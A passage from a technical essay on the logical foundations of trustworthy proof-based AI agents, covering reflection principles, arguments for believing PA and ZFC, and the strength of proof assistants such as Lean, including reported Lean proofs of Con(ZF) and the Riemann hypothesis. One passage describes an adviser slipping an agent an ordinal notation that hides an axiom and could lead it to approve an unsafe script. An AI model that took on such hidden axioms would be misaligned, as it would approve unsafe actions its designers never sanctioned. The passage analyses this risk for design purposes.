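A proof-based agent also can't drop L3, because L3 holds for provability in any theory with enough arithmetic. Ahrenbach's logics fit an agent that, like people, doesn't always know what it believes. This would be a defect in a plant controller, because the controller couldn't always tell what it had already proved.

### What each construction costs

| Construction | What it gives | Price |
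|---|---|---|
| T-n: reflection for the next theory if ψ(n) | An endless chain, with trust in successors for every goal | Each theory wrongly proves that ZF is inconsistent, and agents may put off a task forever |
| Uₙ: consistency of the next theory if ψ(n) | An endless chain of sound theories, for goals that forbid something | No trust in claims that something will happen; successors prove slightly less |
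| Vₙ: 1-consistency of the next theory, subject to a slower test | An endless chain of sound theories, for alarms as well as the valve | Later agents need impractically long to confirm that they may trust the next |
| PA_κ: reflection with κ lowered by 1 | Every agent uses the same theory, which is conservative over PA | The agent must reason as though its goal ended after κ steps |
| Assertibility predicate W | Permission to act on the news that a statement is provable | No safe delegation: with the nonstandard constants, every action is licensed |
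| Willard's arithmetics | A theory that proves its own consistency | No proof that products, or in some versions successors, always exist; no general trust in a copy |
| Logics without positive introspection | An agent can believe that its beliefs are consistent | It may not know what it believes, and its knowledge operator is still paradoxical |

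## What justifies believing a strong theory

Every construction so far assumes that the designers start with a theory that is at least consistent. Adding axioms can never make that assumption safer. A proof in a weak theory is still a proof in every extension of it, so a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in any theory that contains PA. Simpson therefore suggests reading "stronger" as "less surely consistent". If the agent's base theory is inconsistent, the agent can prove every statement, including that opening the valve is safe.

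Evidence that a strong theory is consistent also supports the consistency of weaker ones. Mathematicians have worked in ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, which also counts in favour of PA and PRA, since ZFC can reproduce any contradiction in them. But this is weak evidence that no very long proof leads to a contradiction, so designers who want a stronger theory need another reason to believe its axioms.

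### Finitism

The most cautious reason comes from David Hilbert's finitism, which deals only with numerals one can write as rows of strokes and operations one can carry out on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* explains that a finitist reads "1 + n = n + 1 for every n" as a conditional claim that the equation will hold for any numeral someone supplies, not as a description of an infinite collection. The finitist cannot make sense of the claim's negation, "for some n the equation fails", because nobody can try all the numbers. A theory's consistency is also a conditional claim, that any sequence of formulas someone supplies will not be a proof of 0 = 1.

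Hilbert gave examples of finitist reasoning but did not define it in general. In 1981, William Tait argued that primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) captures it exactly. He held that finitist reasoning is the minimum that all non-trivial reasoning about numbers presupposes, because it uses only the idea of a number as the form of a finite sequence. A primitive recursive definition gives a function's value at 0 and a way to get from each value to the next, just as we build up the number itself step by step. Tait calls finitist reasoning "indubitable" because a sceptic who reasons about numbers at all already relies on it.

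Others have drawn the line elsewhere:

| Analysis | Functions that count as finitist | Matching theory |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Parsons | those definable from addition and multiplication by bounded recursion, which excludes exponentiation | weaker than EFA |
| Mihai Ganea | those computable within a fixed tower of exponentials | EFA |
| Tait | primitive recursive functions | PRA |
| Georg Kreisel | those that PA proves total | PA |

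Tait's criterion may favour a weaker theory than PRA, since EFA already allows non-trivial reasoning about numbers. Schirn and Niebergall (2005) object in *Finitism = PRA?* that Tait's conditions are not faithful to Hilbert. In a 2021 mailing-list post, *Finitism and primitive recursive arithmetic*, Tait conceded overstating the case about what Hilbert meant, but said the main concern was what finitism *should* mean.

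For a designer, the conceptual question matters more than the historical one. If Tait is right, an agent that reasons in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) makes no assumption that its designers could seriously doubt. But PRA cannot prove that the size-change termination test is sound, so the agent could not rely on this standard verification tool. Only Kreisel's reading would justify a theory strong enough to prove the test sound.

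### Gentzen's consistency proof

Gerhard Gentzen tried to justify PA by proving it consistent from assumptions that a finitist might accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* describes the argument:

1. Suppose PA proves a contradiction.
2. A primitive recursive procedure assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA.
3. Another such procedure turns any proof of a contradiction into a different proof of a contradiction, with a smaller ordinal.
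4. Repeating step 3 gives an endless falling sequence of ordinals below ε₀.
5. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

A later version of the proof, which Kurt Schütte studied, shows where ε₀ comes from. It replaces induction with a rule for inferring "for every n, A(n)" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Each proof in PA then unfolds into an infinite tree whose height is ω plus some finite number. The lemmas are then removed in rounds, starting with the most complex, and each round can raise the height from α to ω^α. A proof in PA needs only finitely many rounds, so the final height is below a finite tower of ω's and therefore below ε₀. A contradiction can't have a proof without lemmas, because such a proof contains only parts of its conclusion.

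Everything except step 5 is finitist on Tait's account. Step 5 requires induction up to ε₀, but only for primitive recursive properties. PRA with this added principle proves Con(PA), which PA can't prove, but it doesn't prove ordinary induction for formulas with many quantifiers, which PA takes as axioms. So the proof replaces PA's infinitely many induction axioms with a claim about one ordering of finite expressions, rather than simply assuming PA and something more.

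It is debatable whether the claim that no sequence falls forever below ε₀ is more certain than PA. The usual argument for it works up through ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, using the fact that if no sequence falls forever below α, then none falls forever below ω^α. Each exponential requires induction for a more complex formula, and reaching ε₀ requires all of them, so people who doubt induction for complex formulas would doubt this argument too. Gentzen nevertheless called the principle "indisputable", and Gaisi Takeuti defended it with thought experiments about concretely given sequences. Stephen Kleene thought it was a matter for individual judgement.

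For designers who don't share that doubt, the proof gives a second reason to believe PA is consistent. PA is consistent if its axioms are true of the natural numbers, and also if no computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever.

### Reductive proof theory

Solomon Feferman generalized Gentzen's approach into a project of reducing theories that rest on doubtful ideas to theories that rest on clearer ones. Theory T₁ reduces to theory T₂ for a class of statements if a primitive recursive program turns every T₁ proof of a statement in the class into a T₂ proof of it, and PRA proves that the program always works. Someone who accepts only T₂ can then use T₁ to prove statements in that class. Friedman's theorem about WKL0 and PRA, which Sieg proved by finitist means, is one example.

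An older example concerns intuitionists, who reject the law that every statement is either true or false. Heyting arithmetic has PA's axioms but not this law. Kurt Gödel and Gentzen each found a way to translate PA into Heyting arithmetic, replacing "A or B" with "A and B are not both false", and "some x has property A" with "not every x lacks property A". Heyting arithmetic proves the translation of every theorem of PA. Since 0 = 1 translates to itself, a contradiction in PA would give one in Heyting arithmetic. Intuitionists can therefore be confident that PA is consistent while rejecting its logic.

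Reducing one theory to another gives a reason to trust the first only to someone who already trusts the second. In a related point, Hofweber's *Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool* distinguishes foundational questions, such as which theory is stronger or which axioms a theorem needs, from questions about what mathematical truth or knowledge is. Answering the foundational questions does not by itself settle the others.

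### Predicativity and its limit

A definition is impredicative if it picks out a set by referring to a collection that already includes that set. "The numbers that belong to every set with property P" is impredicative if the set it defines might itself have property P. Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell blamed such definitions for the paradoxes of early set theory. Predicativists accept the natural numbers as a completed collection and build every other set from them, one stage at a time. Simpson matches this position and several others to the main subsystems of second-order arithmetic:

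| Theory | Position that supports it |
|---|---|
| RCA0 | computable mathematics |
| WKL0 | finitistic reductionism: its Π⁰₂ theorems have finitist proofs |
| ACA0 | predicativity |
| ATR0 | predicative reductionism: its Π¹₁ theorems have predicative proofs |
| Π¹₁-CA0 | impredicative mathematics |

Predicativists can go beyond ACA0. Kreisel proposed that someone who accepts a theory should also accept reflection for it, and so climb the reflection ladder. Predicativists may step onto rung α only after proving, on a rung they have already reached, that α is well-ordered. Feferman and Schütte independently calculated where this climb ends. It reaches every ordinal in a sequence γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, ..., where γ₀ is 1, γ₁ is ε₀ and the later ones are far larger. It never reaches the sequence's limit, Γ₀, so most logicians take Γ₀ to be the limit of predicative reasoning.

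Weaver, in *Predicativity beyond Γ0*, objects that a rational agent should be able to reason beyond any limit of this kind. If we can show that the agent would accept every statement in some set, the agent should be able to see this too, and could then accept a statement outside the set, such as one asserting the set's consistency. Here the step from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ uses the same argument for every n, and predicativists accept induction on the natural numbers. They should therefore conclude that every γₙ is well-ordered, and hence that Γ₀ is too.

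The dispute is about the difference between a rule and an axiom, as with Parikh's rule. Kreisel's predicativist may use the rule "having proved that a is well-ordered and that rung a proves A, conclude A". Weaver asks why the predicativist can't also accept the general statement that this works for every a, which would be enough to reach Γ₀. Koskensilta, in *"Refutation" of the Feferman-Schutte analysis of predicativism*, replies that seeing what all the cases have in common requires the general notion of a well-founded tree, while checking a particular case does not. On this reply, predicativists lack that notion, so they can't take this general view of their own reasoning.

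Weaver also argues that, even below Γ₀, the climb allows steps that predicativists cannot justify. They can prove that induction along α works for every *set*, but to trust the theory at step α they need induction for soundness, a property that may not define a set. In *Predicative well-ordering* (2018), Weaver reports meeting only one reply, that predicativists directly grasp the inference from the first kind of induction to the second in each case. Weaver finds this absurd because predicativists would also have to be unable to notice that they can do this in general.

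Other logicians have questioned the status of Γ₀. A post to the same mailing list, *Weaver's error?*, defends it as an interesting stopping place that fits the informal idea of predicativity, but finds no convincing analysis of predicativity so far. *Poincaré–Weyl's Predicativity* (Avron, 2024) develops a predicative set theory that can define Γ₀ and much larger ordinals.

A designer who chooses ACA0 can avoid this argument, because ACA0 is much weaker than the disputed theories. But an agent with a fixed base theory can't meet Weaver's standard for a rational agent, because it can't prove its own theory sound.

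### The case for ZFC and large cardinals

None of these arguments is enough to justify believing ZFC. Its supporters usually appeal first to a picture in which sets form in stages, with each stage containing every possible collection of the sets formed before it. ZFC describes how these stages behave, and large cardinal axioms extend them. Many set theorists find it arbitrary to stop at ZFC, since the sets below an inaccessible cardinal already satisfy all of ZFC's axioms and the picture gives no reason for the stages to end there.

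The second argument is based on what the axioms achieve. Penelope Maddy proposed that set theorists should "maximize interpretability strength", which in practice usually means preferring the axioms with greater consistency strength. This fails as general advice because, for some statements φ, adding either φ or its negation to ZFC raises its strength, and nobody can adopt both. Walsh explains that the known examples are artificial. The advice has not led to a conflict for natural theories.

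John Steel's observation that natural theories agree about arithmetic strengthens this argument. The observation covers extensions of ZFC that set theorists proposed for quite different reasons, including large cardinals, axioms about infinite games and axioms about a technique called forcing. For natural theories at least as strong as ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals (a type of large cardinal), the agreement extends to statements about real numbers. Of any two such theories, one proves every theorem about real numbers that the other proves.

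Agreement between independent approaches is good evidence that they are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of consistency, because set theorists discard any axiom that leads to a contradiction, so the remaining axioms would look orderly in any case. Some attractive axioms have produced contradictions. Gottlob Frege's principle that every property determines a set led to Russell's paradox. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a very strong large cardinal axiom, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts ZFC.

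Hermann Weyl suggested another kind of support in 1925, when he compared infinite mathematics with theoretical physics. Physicists test a theory as a whole against experience, rather than sentence by sentence. ZFC can be tested this way too. It proves many Π⁰₁ statements, and a calculation that refuted any one of them would show that ZFC is inconsistent. No calculation has done so, but calculations can check only small cases. This record supports ordinary uses of ZFC better than it supports relying on every proof that a powerful successor might find.

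### Doubts about PA and ZFC

A few mathematicians have doubted even PA. Edward Nelson argued that its induction principle is circular. Induction is supposed to explain what the natural numbers are, but the formulas it applies to may quantify over all the natural numbers, as if that collection were already clear. Nelson also doubted that 2^n exists for every n, and developed as much arithmetic as he could in theories that Robinson arithmetic can interpret. His doubt about 2^n would rule out PRA and even EFA as base theories, because both prove that 2^n always exists.

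In September 2011 Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. He used Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, there is a length ℓ such that the theory never proves that a particular number can only be printed by programs longer than ℓ bits. Nelson applied this inside a long series of restricted systems, using the same ℓ each time. Terence Tao pointed out that ℓ has to be large enough to allow for a description of the system. The series contained more than 2^ℓ systems, so some were too complex to describe in ℓ bits, and the theorem did not apply to those systems with that ℓ. Daniel Tausk also found the error, and Nelson withdrew the claim within days.

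The failure of this argument does not resolve Nelson's doubt about induction. Neither does Gentzen's proof, because it uses induction up to ε₀, and Nelson rejected much weaker principles. But people who share his doubt would have to do without exponentiation, which most of mathematics uses freely, and so far they have found no contradiction that would justify this.

In a 2010 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, Vladimir Voevodsky, a 2002 Fields medalist, treated the inconsistency of arithmetic as a real possibility and asked how mathematics could carry on. He suggested looking for formal systems in which people could recognize reliable proofs even if the system as a whole was inconsistent. A designer can take a modest step in this direction by having an agent look for proofs of its most important safety claims in a weak theory first. Any proofs it finds there would not be affected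 by a contradiction that depends on stronger axioms.

### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Many logicians hold that people who accept a theory are implicitly committed to its soundness. If so, believing PA already means believing PA + Con(PA), and adding the second theory's extra axiom takes no new justification. Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai tested this claim by looking for simpler principles that imply it. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* states two:

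- **Invariance:** if a polynomial-time program turns every proof in T into a proof of the same statement in T′, and the weak theory S¹₂ can verify this, then whoever accepts T′ has all the commitments of someone who accepts T.
- **Reflection:** if S¹₂ proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all *axioms* of T, then whoever accepts T is committed to "for every x, A(x)".

Together they imply uniform reflection:

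1. Choose any formula A(x). For each pair of numbers p and n, let R(p, n) be the sentence "if p encodes a proof in T of A(n), then A(n)".
2. T proves each R(p, n) separately, because it can check any particular p.
3. Let T′ be T with every R(p, n) added as an axiom. A polynomial-time program can replace each new axiom with its proof in T, so by invariance T′ brings no commitments that T lacks.
4. S¹₂ proves that every R(p, n) is an axiom of T′. By the reflection principle, whoever accepts T′ is committed to "for all p and n, R(p, n)".
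5. This is uniform reflection for A, and by step 3 whoever accepts T is committed to it too.

The two principles yield uniform reflection only when combined. Invariance alone adds no commitments beyond a theory's theorems, since it holds if those theorems are the only commitments. The second principle alone also adds none for theories such as PA, whose axioms come from simple templates. Together, the principles yield nothing beyond uniform reflection, since both hold if the commitments of T are the theorems of T plus uniform reflection for T.

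The weak point is the switch of axioms in step 3. People who accept PA usually accept all its induction axioms at once because they see why induction works. They accept each sentence R(p, n) because of a separate calculation. The second principle does not distinguish between these reasons. Combined with invariance, it allows us to infer "every instance holds" from "T proves every instance", which is close to the reflectively coherent quantified belief that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted for agents. Someone who doubts that inference has no reason to accept both principles.

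Walter Dean objected more broadly in 2015 that some positions are "epistemically stable", meaning that they give a coherent reason to accept a theory without giving any reason to accept statements it can't prove. Tait's finitism is an example. PRA with uniform reflection for PRA proves everything that PA does, so a finitist who was committed to reflection would have to give up finitism. Another example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the truths we can see from our understanding of the natural numbers alone, so that seeing that Con(PA) is true requires further ideas.

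Nicolai and Mario Piazza replied in 2019 by dividing implicit commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a minimal core, which includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true. This core can be conservative, as some theories of truth are, so the finitist can accept it without accepting PA. Any further commitment depends on the person's reasons for accepting the theory. Nicolai and Piazza thus keep a form of implicit commitment but give up the claim that it always includes reflection.

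Łełyk and Nicolai's derivation also forces Dean's finitist to reject at least one of two plausible principles. The finitist can't avoid Con(PRA), the statement that PRA is consistent, by refusing reflection only for formulas with quantifiers, because reflection for quantifier-free formulas already implies it. As Simpson notes, a finitist can understand this statement but can't prove it. Tait answers that finitists have no general notion of function or proof, so they can't reason that everything PRA proves is true. This position is consistent, but it requires a limited point of view that the rest of us don't share.

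Designers have less freedom than philosophers here. If they let an agent act on any Π⁰₁ theorem of T, they are relying on Con(T), whether or not they would assert it. Adding Con(T) to the agent's axioms takes slightly more trust, because T + Con(T) is inconsistent if T wrongly proves its own inconsistency, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. Designers who believe that all of T's theorems are true can rule this out, and they have equally good reason to accept T with uniform reflection added, iterated any finite number of times.

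### Why repeated reflection is not a free source of strength

If believing a theory justifies believing the next stronger one, it seems that an agent could keep strengthening its theory until it proved whatever it needed. Alan Turing studied this idea in 1939. He started from a theory T, added its consistency statement, then added the consistency statement of the result, and continued into the infinite ordinals. He proved that for every true Π⁰₁ statement φ, a theory of this kind at stage ω + 1 proves φ.

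The catch is in how one describes the stages. The theory at stage ω + 1 contains a statement that the theory at stage ω is consistent, and to write this down one needs a program that lists the earlier stages. Such a program is called an ordinal notation, and ω has infinitely many of them. Suppose φ is the statement that every number passes some check. Turing's result then follows from a well-chosen notation:

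1. Write a program e that lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on while testing numbers. If it ever finds a number that fails the check, it lists stage ω + 1 instead. (The diagonal lemma allows e to refer to the stage that comes after its own list.)
2. If φ is true, e lists exactly the finite stages, so it is a correct notation for ω.
3. If φ is false, the theory at stage ω contains the theory at stage ω + 1, and so it contains a statement of its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
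4. T can prove step 3. The theory at stage ω + 1 therefore proves "if φ is false, the theory at stage ω is inconsistent".
5. It also has the axiom that the theory at stage ω is consistent, so it proves φ.

The proof is valid, but we can't learn from it whether φ is true. To know that e is a notation for ω, we must already know that the search never finds a failure. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value".

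Feferman replaced consistency with stronger reflection principles. According to *In Memoriam Solomon Feferman 1928–2016*, iterating local reflection does not prove every true Π⁰₂ statement, but iterating uniform reflection along suitable notations proves every true statement of arithmetic. Walsh adds that each such statement can be proved using a notation for some ordinal below ω^(ω^ω + 1), which is far below ε₀. Finding the notation is again the difficulty. Feferman showed that a single path through the notations can yield all the truths of arithmetic, but defining such a path is harder than defining arithmetical truth.

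Fixing one natural system of notations in advance prevents the trick. The ladder is then a useful measure of strength, as in Beklemishev's ordinals, but there is no reason to expect it to settle any particular question the agent cares about. Kreisel's requirement also prevents the trick, because the agent must first prove on an earlier rung that the notation is well-ordered. If φ is false, the ordering that e describes is circular, because stage ω + 1 comes before stage ω. Proving that the ordering is well-ordered therefore requires proving φ.

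An agent that accepts an adviser's notations without such a proof is accepting hidden axioms. Suppose the adviser builds the notation e from the claim that script c never opens the valve. If the claim is true, the agent gains a correct theorem it had no independent reason to believe. If it is false, the agent's new theory is inconsistent, so the agent will approve every script, including c.

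## What the proof assistants used by AI assume

An agent that relies on a proof assistant also takes on axioms, because accepting every proof the kernel accepts means trusting the theory the kernel implements. Designers often choose a base theory unintentionally, for example by picking Lean for its library and adopting its axioms as a result. The main systems range in strength from slightly above PA to well above ZFC.

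### From ACL2 to Mizar

ACL2, which chip designers use to verify processors, is the weakest of the main systems. Its logic covers recursive functions on finite data such as numbers and lists. A user who defines a recursive function must show that an ordinal below ε₀, computed from the function's arguments, decreases with every recursive call. Proofs may also use induction along these ordinals. This induction is enough for Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent, so ACL2's logic is a little stronger than PA. For example, ACL2 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which PA cannot prove.

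HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use versions of simple type theory. The theory starts with a type of truth values and an infinite type, and for any two types it has a type of functions from one to the other. A set of numbers is a function from numbers to truth values, so the theory can describe numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on up to any fixed finite level. McLarty (2011) notes in *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic* that simple type theory with infinity is equiconsistent with a weak set theory named after Saunders Mac Lane. This set theory proves that, starting from the natural numbers, you can take the power set 12 times in a row, or any other specified number of times. It can't prove the single statement that this works for every n, but ZFC can.

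Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, a type theory in which types can depend on values. Rocq leaves excluded middle ("every statement is true or false") and choice as optional axioms, while Lean's library uses both freely.

Mizar and the main Metamath library use set theory directly. Metamath can check proofs from any axioms, but its largest library is based on ZFC and uses a stronger axiom for only a few results. Mizar always includes that axiom, which says that every set belongs to a universe. A universe is a set so large that the usual operations on its members never lead outside it. *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?* (McLarty, 2010) explains that an uncountable universe consists of all the sets below an inaccessible cardinal, so the axiom implies that there are arbitrarily large inaccessible cardinals.

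| System | Main assumptions | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ACL2 | recursion and induction along the ordinals below ε₀ | slightly above PA |
| HOL4, HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | simple type theory, an infinite type, choice | above second-order arithmetic, far below ZFC |
| Rocq without added axioms | inductive types, a type of propositions, a series of universes | not settled: whether this kind of theory proves Con(ZF) is open |
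| Metamath's main library | ZFC for nearly all results | ZFC |
| Lean; Rocq with choice and excluded middle | as for Rocq, plus choice | ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for every n |
| Mizar | ZFC, and every set belongs to a universe | above Lean, below ZFC + a measurable cardinal |

### How Lean compares with set theory

In Lean, each proposition is a type whose elements are its proofs. To prove a proposition, one constructs an element of that type, and the kernel checks that the element has that type. Types belong to larger types called universes. Prop contains the propositions, Type 0 contains ordinary types such as Nat (the natural numbers), Type 1 contains Type 0, and so on without end.

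Lean's library adds three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation holds between two objects, they become equal in the quotient type that the relation defines.
- `Classical.choice`: a proof that a type has an element yields an element of it.

Excluded middle follows from these three.

In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to build set theory inside this kind of type theory, using an idea of Peter Aczel's. A set is a tree with one branch for each element of some type. Each branch is itself a tree, and the branches are the set's members. The tree with no branches is the empty set. Two trees count as the same set if every branch of each is the same set as some branch of the other. With choice and n + 2 universes, these trees satisfy all the axioms of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals.

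In a 2019 thesis, Mario Carneiro interpreted Lean's types as sets. Each universe Type n becomes the collection of all sets below an inaccessible cardinal. A proposition becomes the empty set if it is false and a set with one member if it is true. Each expression becomes a member of the set that interprets its type, so a false proposition can't have a proof, because its set has no members.

The matching set theory, ZFC∞, adds to ZFC a separate axiom for each n, stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. This is weaker than adding a single axiom that there are infinitely many, although people often describe ZFC∞ that way. The single axiom would prove, for all n at once, that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Any proof of a contradiction in Lean uses finitely many universes, so it would give a contradiction in ZFC with finitely many inaccessibles. Werner's trees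 give the converse, so Lean's theory and ZFC∞ are equiconsistent.

Carneiro's thesis described Lean before its current version, Lean 4. Carneiro (2024) warns in *Lean4Lean* that Lean 4 has features the consistency proof does not directly cover, including a more general kind of inductive type. The paper also reports an error in the thesis's proof that an expression has essentially only one type. The consistency result still holds, because the thesis also describes a way to build the model without that claim. Two checkers for Lean 4 proofs now have machine-checked proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem.

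### The same theorems about numbers

Equiconsistent theories can differ on whether a program halts, as ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) do. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) ask whether a mathematician who accepts ZFC∞ should believe a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The conjecture is a Π⁰₂ statement, so even if Lean's theory is consistent, a Lean proof would not guarantee that the conjecture is true.

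They answer yes, showing that Lean and ZFC∞ prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic can express every claim in the plant about what a script or controller does. It can also express most everyday claims about real numbers and continuous functions, but not claims about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

Suppose first that ZFC∞ proves a sentence φ. The argument that Lean proves it too runs:

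1. The proof uses finitely many axioms, so ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals proves φ for some n.
2. Werner's trees form a model of that theory inside Lean, so Lean proves that φ holds in the model.
3. Lean can match each element of Nat with a number in the model, and each set of elements of Nat with a set of numbers in the model. It proves that nothing is left over on either side and that the matching respects addition and multiplication.
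4. The two structures therefore satisfy the same sentences, by induction on how φ is built up. So Lean proves φ about Nat.

Bresolin and Mamino have formalized steps 3 and 4 in Lean 4. Now suppose instead that Lean has a proof e of φ:

1. The proof e uses finitely many universes, so ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals can interpret it as Carneiro did.
2. Under this interpretation, e becomes a member of the set for φ, so that set is not empty.
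3. Nat becomes a countable set with the same successor, addition and multiplication as the natural numbers of set theory. (This first requires replacing Nat with an equivalent type from the fragment of Lean that Carneiro's model covers.)
4. By induction on how φ is built up, the set for φ has a member exactly when φ is true of the natural numbers of set theory. So ZFC with that number of inaccessible cardinals proves φ.

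The result depends on how one writes φ in each language. Set theorists identify each natural number with the set of smaller ones, and Lean users use the type Nat. Bresolin and Mamino call these translations natural because users of each system take the translated sentence to mean the same as the original. Other translations can fail. For example, one can construct a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) in Lean, and the "numbers" of that model include one that, within the model, encodes a contradiction in ZFC. If φ were translated as a statement about those numbers, Lean would prove the translation of "ZFC is inconsistent", although it proves Con(ZFC) about Nat. So designers who accept a Lean proof of Safe(c) should check that the formal statement uses Nat in the ordinary way, since the kernel checks only the proof.

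The second argument also gives a way to convert Lean proofs into set-theoretic ones. Bresolin and Mamino suggest a program that would do this for Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. Someone would first have to formalize Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, and it's unclear whether the translated proofs would be short enough to be practical.

Together, the two arguments show that a parent reasoning in Lean can trust what a successor's Lean proofs show about numbers, as long as the proofs stay within some fixed limit on universes. For each n, Lean can build a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. With enough inaccessibles, the model can interpret every Lean proof that uses at most, say, ten universes. The model's numbers match Nat, so the parent can conclude that whatever such a proof shows about numbers is true. The same argument works for any other fixed limit, but by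 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the parent can't remove the limit. Similarly, a parent reasoning in PA can vouch for each fragment IΣₙ but not for PA itself.

### Dropping the axiom of choice

Designers who want to assume less might keep Lean but forbid `Classical.choice`. Until recently there was good reason to think this would make Lean much weaker. Werner's trees need choice to satisfy the replacement axiom, which says that if a rule pairs each member of a set with exactly one object, those objects also form a set. Building the tree for this new set requires a function that produces each branch. A proof that exactly one suitable branch exists doesn't provide that function, because Lean generally doesn't let a program extract data from a proof. Without replacement, the trees seem to satisfy only Zermelo set theory, which is much weaker than ZF.

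*CIC + EM + Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, September 2026) proved that excluded middle alone is enough for Con(ZF), using only Prop, Type 0 and Type 1. The proof relies on an exception to Lean's rule about extracting data. An object is accessible, for a given relation, if every object below it is accessible. Lean lets a program use a proof of accessibility to justify recursion that returns data, such as a set. The relation can be any proposition, even one that no program can decide, so which propositions hold can affect the data that the recursion returns.

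Carneiro uses this to turn a mere description of an ordinal into the ordinal itself:

1. Describe a tree whose root stands for the target ordinal η. The children of each node stand for smaller ordinals that come arbitrarily close to it from below, or for the ordinal just below it if there is one.
2. Run a recursion that computes the children's ordinals and returns the smallest ordinal above them all.
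3. The program can't decide which children exist, so it takes a union over all proofs that a given child exists. If there are none, the union is empty and the child contributes nothing.
4. A large ordinal may need too many children to list in advance. The program therefore computes one child first and uses the result to build a list of names for the others.
5. Given a rule that pairs each member of a set with one object, build one such tree for all the objects together. The recursion returns an ordinal that bounds how late the objects appear in the stages of set formation. One can then pick the objects out of a single set, which is what replacement requires.

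The construction needs a description of the tree that works for every ordinal, without choosing one sequence that approaches the ordinal. Carneiro uses all the definable functions that approach the ordinal from a smaller set together. If some ordinal has no such function, the sets below it form a model of ZF. So either the trees satisfy replacement or there is a smaller model, and ZF is consistent in both cases. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it can't prove that this version of Lean's theory is consistent.

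The proof is about 2,000 lines of Lean, written largely by Anthropic's Claude models, which also proposed the recursion. It shows that a designer who forbids choice but keeps excluded middle still has to trust a theory stronger than ZF. Carneiro expects further universes to supply inaccessible cardinals without choice too, but has not checked this. It is not known whether Lean proves Con(ZF) without choice or excluded middle, or how strong Lean is if it allows recursion on accessibility only for types in Type 0. That restricted form covers most of the recursion in ordinary mathematics and programming.

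The same paper shows that the list of axioms Lean reports for a theorem is a poor guide to the logical strength behind it. Carneiro's theorem, "if every proposition is true or false, then ZF is consistent", takes excluded middle as a hypothesis, and Lean reports that it depends on no axioms. The strength comes from universes and recursion, which never appear on the list because they are part of the type theory.

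### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis assumes

The most famous theorem checked in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof and the formal statement are correct. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

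The Riemann hypothesis is about complex numbers, but it is equivalent to a Π⁰₁ statement about whole numbers. *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis* proves one such equivalence. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H · log H. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.3. If the hypothesis were false, the inequality would fail for infinitely many n, and computing both sides accurately enough for any one of them would disprove the hypothesis.

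An older version by Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson uses only fractions, so a computer can check each case exactly. Davis (2017), in *Riemann Hypothesis as Pi-0-1 arithmetic proposition*, gives it as the claim that, for every positive n,

(the sum of 1/k for all k < g(n), minus n²/2)² < 36n³,

where g is a computable function. As *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem (2023)* explains, the construction uses a product of primes, with each prime appearing once for each of its powers up to a given limit. Davis's inequality says that a sum measuring how densely the primes occur stays within 6n^(3/2) of n²/2.

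Because the Riemann hypothesis has a Π⁰₁ form, trusting a Lean proof of it requires only that Lean's theory be consistent. Lean can formalize the ordinary analysis behind the equivalence, so if Davis's inequality failed for some n, Lean's theory would refute the hypothesis as well as prove it. Anyone who accepts the theory's consistency and the mathematics behind the equivalence should therefore believe the hypothesis, whether or not they believe that inaccessible cardinals exist.

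The proof uses no unusual axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that its five main theorems depend only on `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The other four theorems include the corresponding result for the Dirichlet L-functions, a wider class of functions. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) found that this version depends on the same three axioms. This rules out an extra assumption hidden in the files, but it doesn't show how much of Lean's strength the proof needs. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem gives an upper limit, since it implies that ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals also proves the hypothesis.

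### Whether number theory needs the strength

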